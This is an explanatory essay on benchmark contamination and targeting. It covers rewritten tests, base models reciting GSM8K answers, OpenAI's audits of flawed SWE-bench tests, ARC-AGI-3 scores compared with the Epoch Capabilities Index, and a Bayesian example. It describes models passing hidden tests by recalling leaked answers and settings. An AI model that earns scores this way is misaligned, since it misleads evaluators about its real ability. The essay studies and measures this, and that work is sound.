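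*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeats the comparison with two recent Chinese models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The paper takes these drops as a sign that the models had overfitted to the familiar tasks. But an extra requirement can also make a task harder for a programmer who has never seen the original, and if the changes made the tasks harder for everyone, we would expect two drops of similar size. GSM1k's trials with people addressed this problem. For MaxxBench, a model that had never trained on anything like DeepSWE would be a useful comparison.

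The same paper also looks for direct signs of leakage. Terminal-Bench tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, and it grades the results with hidden checks. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, the model included the vocal ranges used in the hidden checks, although the task does not mention them. This is weaker evidence of leakage than it seems, because a model could know typical vocal ranges from music textbooks.

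A comparison with the previous version is more convincing. When the models solved the tasks normally, a hidden rule appeared in Kimi K3.1 Pro's output on 9 of 63 tasks and in Kimi K3's on only one. Another AI model judged the outputs, so some of the nine may be mistakes. But in an earlier study of the same behaviour, the newer model kept following a hidden rule after Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict it, and general knowledge cannot easily explain that.

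The clearest leaks were in base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained as assistants. The researchers gave four of them a test question and let them keep writing after they had answered it. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out the next questions in the test, in order, with the correct answers. In one programming problem it reproduced the original's misspelling of "example". Over many such runs, it recited 80.1% of the GSM8K test questions with their answers. None of the other three recited more than 5.1%.

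To estimate how much these leaks could matter, the researchers marked every recited question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last of the four models. DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points. The adjustment is deliberately harsh, since a model might have solved some of the recited questions anyway. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score fell from 91% to 17%, and its real ability could lie almost anywhere in between. Recitation shows that a model has seen a question, but not how many points that exposure added, so a test like GSM1k would still be useful here.

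### Tests that reject correct answers

A score can also mislead if the marking is wrong, even when the model hasn't memorised the answers. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model reads a report of a fault or missing feature, then changes the project's code. Small programs called tests, which the model cannot see, check the result, and the model gets credit only if its code passes all of them.

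OpenAI assembled SWE-bench Verified in 2024 after experts had reviewed 1,699 problems from an older benchmark. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigates whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems.

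In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required one particular way of writing the solution. One set of tests checks for a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a programmer who fixes the fault with a function of any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't mention. One problem describes a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests cover three, because the original programmer had fixed all three at once.

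The figure of 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 found difficult. It corresponds to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. If those tests rejected every solution written from the description alone, a perfect programmer would score

(500 − 82) / 500 ≈ 84%.

The best models were already at 80.9%, so the slowdown could reflect the benchmark's limit rather than a slowdown in AI.

The same flaws can overstate the ability of a model that has seen the answers. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a setting called "edit_only" that the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software.

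Suppose two models program equally well and can each fix all 500 faults. One has never seen the projects and scores 84%. The other has memorised the details that half of the 82 faulty tests require, so it passes 41 more problems and scores 92%. The eight-point difference comes entirely from exposure to the projects, and would be smaller if the tests were fair.

OpenAI then looked for exposure more widely. It had GPT-5 question Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and a version of GPT-5.2 about each problem, over up to 15 turns, to see what they could recall. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5 had the answers and might have leaked them, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

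OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark, and it stopped reporting them. The evidence supports that decision, but the audit does not measure how many points exposure added. OpenAI also has an interest in which benchmarks its industry uses, but it included its own model among the contaminated ones and published examples that outsiders can compare with the public code.

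### The replacement had flaws too

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a similar audit of this benchmark and withdraws the recommendation. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken, while a separate group of engineers counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

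Many of the flaws were kinds already found in SWE-bench Verified, and some descriptions pointed models towards the wrong behaviour. These flaws can make a capable model fail. But the auditors also found tests that checked too little and so accepted incomplete solutions, which makes a model look better than it is. This was the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the AI-assisted review.

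The first audit was unlikely to find such lenient tests because OpenAI had chosen problems that o3 often failed, and lenient tests are more common among the problems a model passes. An audit that examines only failures will tend to conclude that a benchmark understates ability.

The counts for SWE-bench Pro also help to check roughly for answers that a model could not have worked out. Excluding the lenient ones, broken tasks make up 23.3% of the benchmark by the AI-assisted count and 24.7% by the engineers' count. A model that failed all of these and solved everything else would score 75–77%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least 25 to 40 tasks whose tests or descriptions the auditors considered unfair.

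A model need not have memorised the answers to pass. A strict test rejects many correct solutions but not all, and a model may guess the expected name from the style of the surrounding code. OpenAI had also found less contamination in this benchmark than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. Still, once a score passes the level that honest work should reach, further gains partly measure how well a model guesses or remembers what the test's author expected.

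### Comparing one test with many

Researchers can check whether practice on one kind of task has helped with others by comparing results on a targeted test with a broad index. Rewriting and auditing do not show this. One such index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by the research organisation METR, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

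Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its table lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 155.0, and its page on GPT-6 Astra lists that model at 167. At that rate, starting from o1-mini, the leader in September 2024, the best score would have reached about 164 when Astra appeared. Astra was therefore somewhat above the trend, but within the index's uncertainty of about three points either way for recent models.

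Over the same period, ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from 0.50% for Opus 4.6 to 62.7% for Astra with the Standard harness. That is a 125-fold increase, while the index rose steadily. The difference could mean that developers had trained for the games, but steady progress can also produce a sudden jump on a single test.

### How steady progress can produce a jump

To estimate the index, Epoch AI assumes that the score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve called a logistic:

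expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ECI − midpoint)))

The midpoint is the ECI at which a model is expected to score 50%. The slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, scores tend to stay low until models are good enough to answer most of them, then rise quickly. If the questions range from easy to very hard, scores rise slowly.

The two ARC-AGI-3 scores are enough to draw such a curve. The logistic becomes a straight line when each score is converted to log-odds, the natural logarithm of score / (1 − score). This is −5.29 for Opus 4.6 and 0.52 for Astra, so

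slope = (0.52 + 5.29) / (167 − 155.0) ≈ 0.48 per ECI point

midpoint = 167 − 0.52 / 0.48 ≈ 165.9.

On this curve, a score rises from 10% to 90% as the ECI rises by about nine points, which takes about eight months at the recent pace. General progress alone could therefore explain the jump. But the calculation can't rule out targeting, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can be made to fit almost any two points.

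The table tests the curve on other models by comparing its predictions with the models' official scores from the Standard harness. The range gives the curve's predictions at the two ends of Epoch AI's 90% interval for each model's ECI.

| Model | ECI | Predicted score | Range | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 1.9% | 0.7–5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 2.9% | 1–10% | 0.4% |
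| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 8.7% | 3–33% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 10.9% | 3–35% | 30.2% |

The predictions for Opus 4.8 and Sol are close to their actual results. GPT-5.5 did much worse than predicted, and Opus 5 did nearly three times as well as predicted. Opus 5's result still fits within the uncertainty of its ECI, so by itself it is not good evidence of targeting.

The difference between Sol and Opus 5 is harder to explain by general ability, since their ECI scores are almost the same. Anthropic may have trained Opus 5 on similar games, or Opus 5 may be better at exploring than at other things. The harness may also contribute. OpenAI nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games by using its own memory settings. The same proportional gain on the semi-private games would raise Sol's score to about 22%, closing much of the gap but not all of it. The curve doesn't show which of these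 explanations is right.

### Why the curve settles so little

ARC-AGI-3's curve is steep enough to raise some suspicion. Similar two-point estimates from Epoch AI's published scores give slopes of about 0.15 for GSM8K, 0.19 for the first three tiers of FrontierMath and 0.25 for a set of competition mathematics problems. ARC-AGI-3's curve is two to three times as steep. Training for the games after their release in March would steepen the curve, because later models' scores would rise by more than their general ability warrants.

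ARC-AGI-3's scoring rule would also make scores rise more steeply. A logistic curve suits a test scored by the share of questions answered correctly, but ARC-AGI-3 squares a measure of efficiency and gives later levels more weight. A modest improvement can therefore raise the score a lot, even without practice on the games.

Ideally, an outsider would draw the curve using models that nobody could have trained for the test, then check whether later models scored above it. This doesn't work for ARC-AGI-3, because the leading models from before its release all scored close to zero, and it's almost impossible to tell from those scores how steeply the curve will rise.

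A Stanford University laboratory has fitted a related model to individual levels of the public games and reports the results on a page also titled *ARC-AGI-3*. The laboratory tested the model on results not used in the fitting, comparing a level that a system completed with one that it failed. The model gave the completed level a higher probability of success 96.5% of the time. This supports the idea that ability and difficulty follow a regular pattern, but it covers only five systems. Success is also easier to predict because systems play the levels in order, so one that gets stuck on level 2 cannot complete level 3.

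Epoch AI recalculates every model's ECI when it adds new results, so a figure from one edition may not match another. For example, one edition lists Opus 4.6 at 155.6 instead of 155.0. Using 155.6 changes the slope to 0.51 and lowers the predicted score for GPT-5.5 from 2.9% to about 2.3%, still well above the actual 0.4%.

The comparison would also be partly circular if the ECI included ARC tests, because targeting ARC would raise the ECI score that the ARC result is compared with. The effect is probably small because the ECI combines dozens of benchmarks, and Epoch AI could remove it by calculating the index without ARC.

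A more serious problem is that developers also target many of the other benchmarks. Epoch AI acknowledges that this can make the ECI overestimate some models, and says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, target benchmarks more aggressively. If a company trains a model for twenty popular tests at once, the model's ECI will rise along with its score on each test. A score that agrees with the index is therefore evidence of general progress only if the index contains enough tests that nobody has trained for.

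### How much a pass should change a forecast

Suppose a forecaster has named a test as a sign of some general ability and wants to know how much to raise their estimate that a system has that ability when it passes. In this invented example, the forecaster starts with an estimate of 20%. If nobody has targeted the test, a system with the ability passes 80% of the time, and one without it passes 5% of the time. If developers have targeted the test, those figures rise to 95% and 40%.

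It is easiest to imagine 1,000 such systems, of which 200 have the ability and 800 do not.

| | Pass, with the ability | Pass, without it | Chance of the ability after a pass | Chance of the ability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No targeting | 160 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 80% | 5% |
| Targeting | 190 of 200 | 320 of 800 | 37% | 2% |

If developers don't target the test, 160 of the 200 systems that pass have the ability, so a pass raises the forecaster's belief that a system has it from 20% to 80%. If developers do target the test, 510 systems pass and only 190 of them have the ability, so a pass raises that belief to only 37%. A pass is still evidence for the ability in this case, but it is much weaker.

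If a system still fails after developers have trained hard for the test, however, the failure is stronger evidence that the ability is missing. The forecaster's belief that the system has the ability falls to 2%, compared with 5% if nobody had trained for the test.

Most of the difference comes from the systems that lack the ability. If targeting raised their pass rate only from 5% to 10%, a pass would still raise the belief to 70%. Outsiders most need to estimate these systems' pass rate after targeting, and the available checks help with different parts of that estimate. A rewritten test can show how much a model gained from particular questions. An audit can show how often the marking rewards an answer that the model could not have worked out. An index may show whether a score has risen further than the model's other results suggest.

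Forecasters often do not know whether a developer targeted the test. If they put the chance of targeting at 50% before the result, a pass raises their belief in general ability to 49%. It also raises the chance of targeting to 72%, because targeted systems pass more often.

A second test that nobody has targeted can recover much of the lost evidence. Suppose the original pass rates apply to it, 80% for systems with the ability and 5% for systems without it. If a system that passed the targeted test also passes this one, the probability that it has the ability rises from 37% to 90%. This assumes that a system without the ability is no more likely to pass the second test for having passed the first. If both tests use the same kind of puzzle, practice for the first will also help with the second, and the second pass will add much less evidence.
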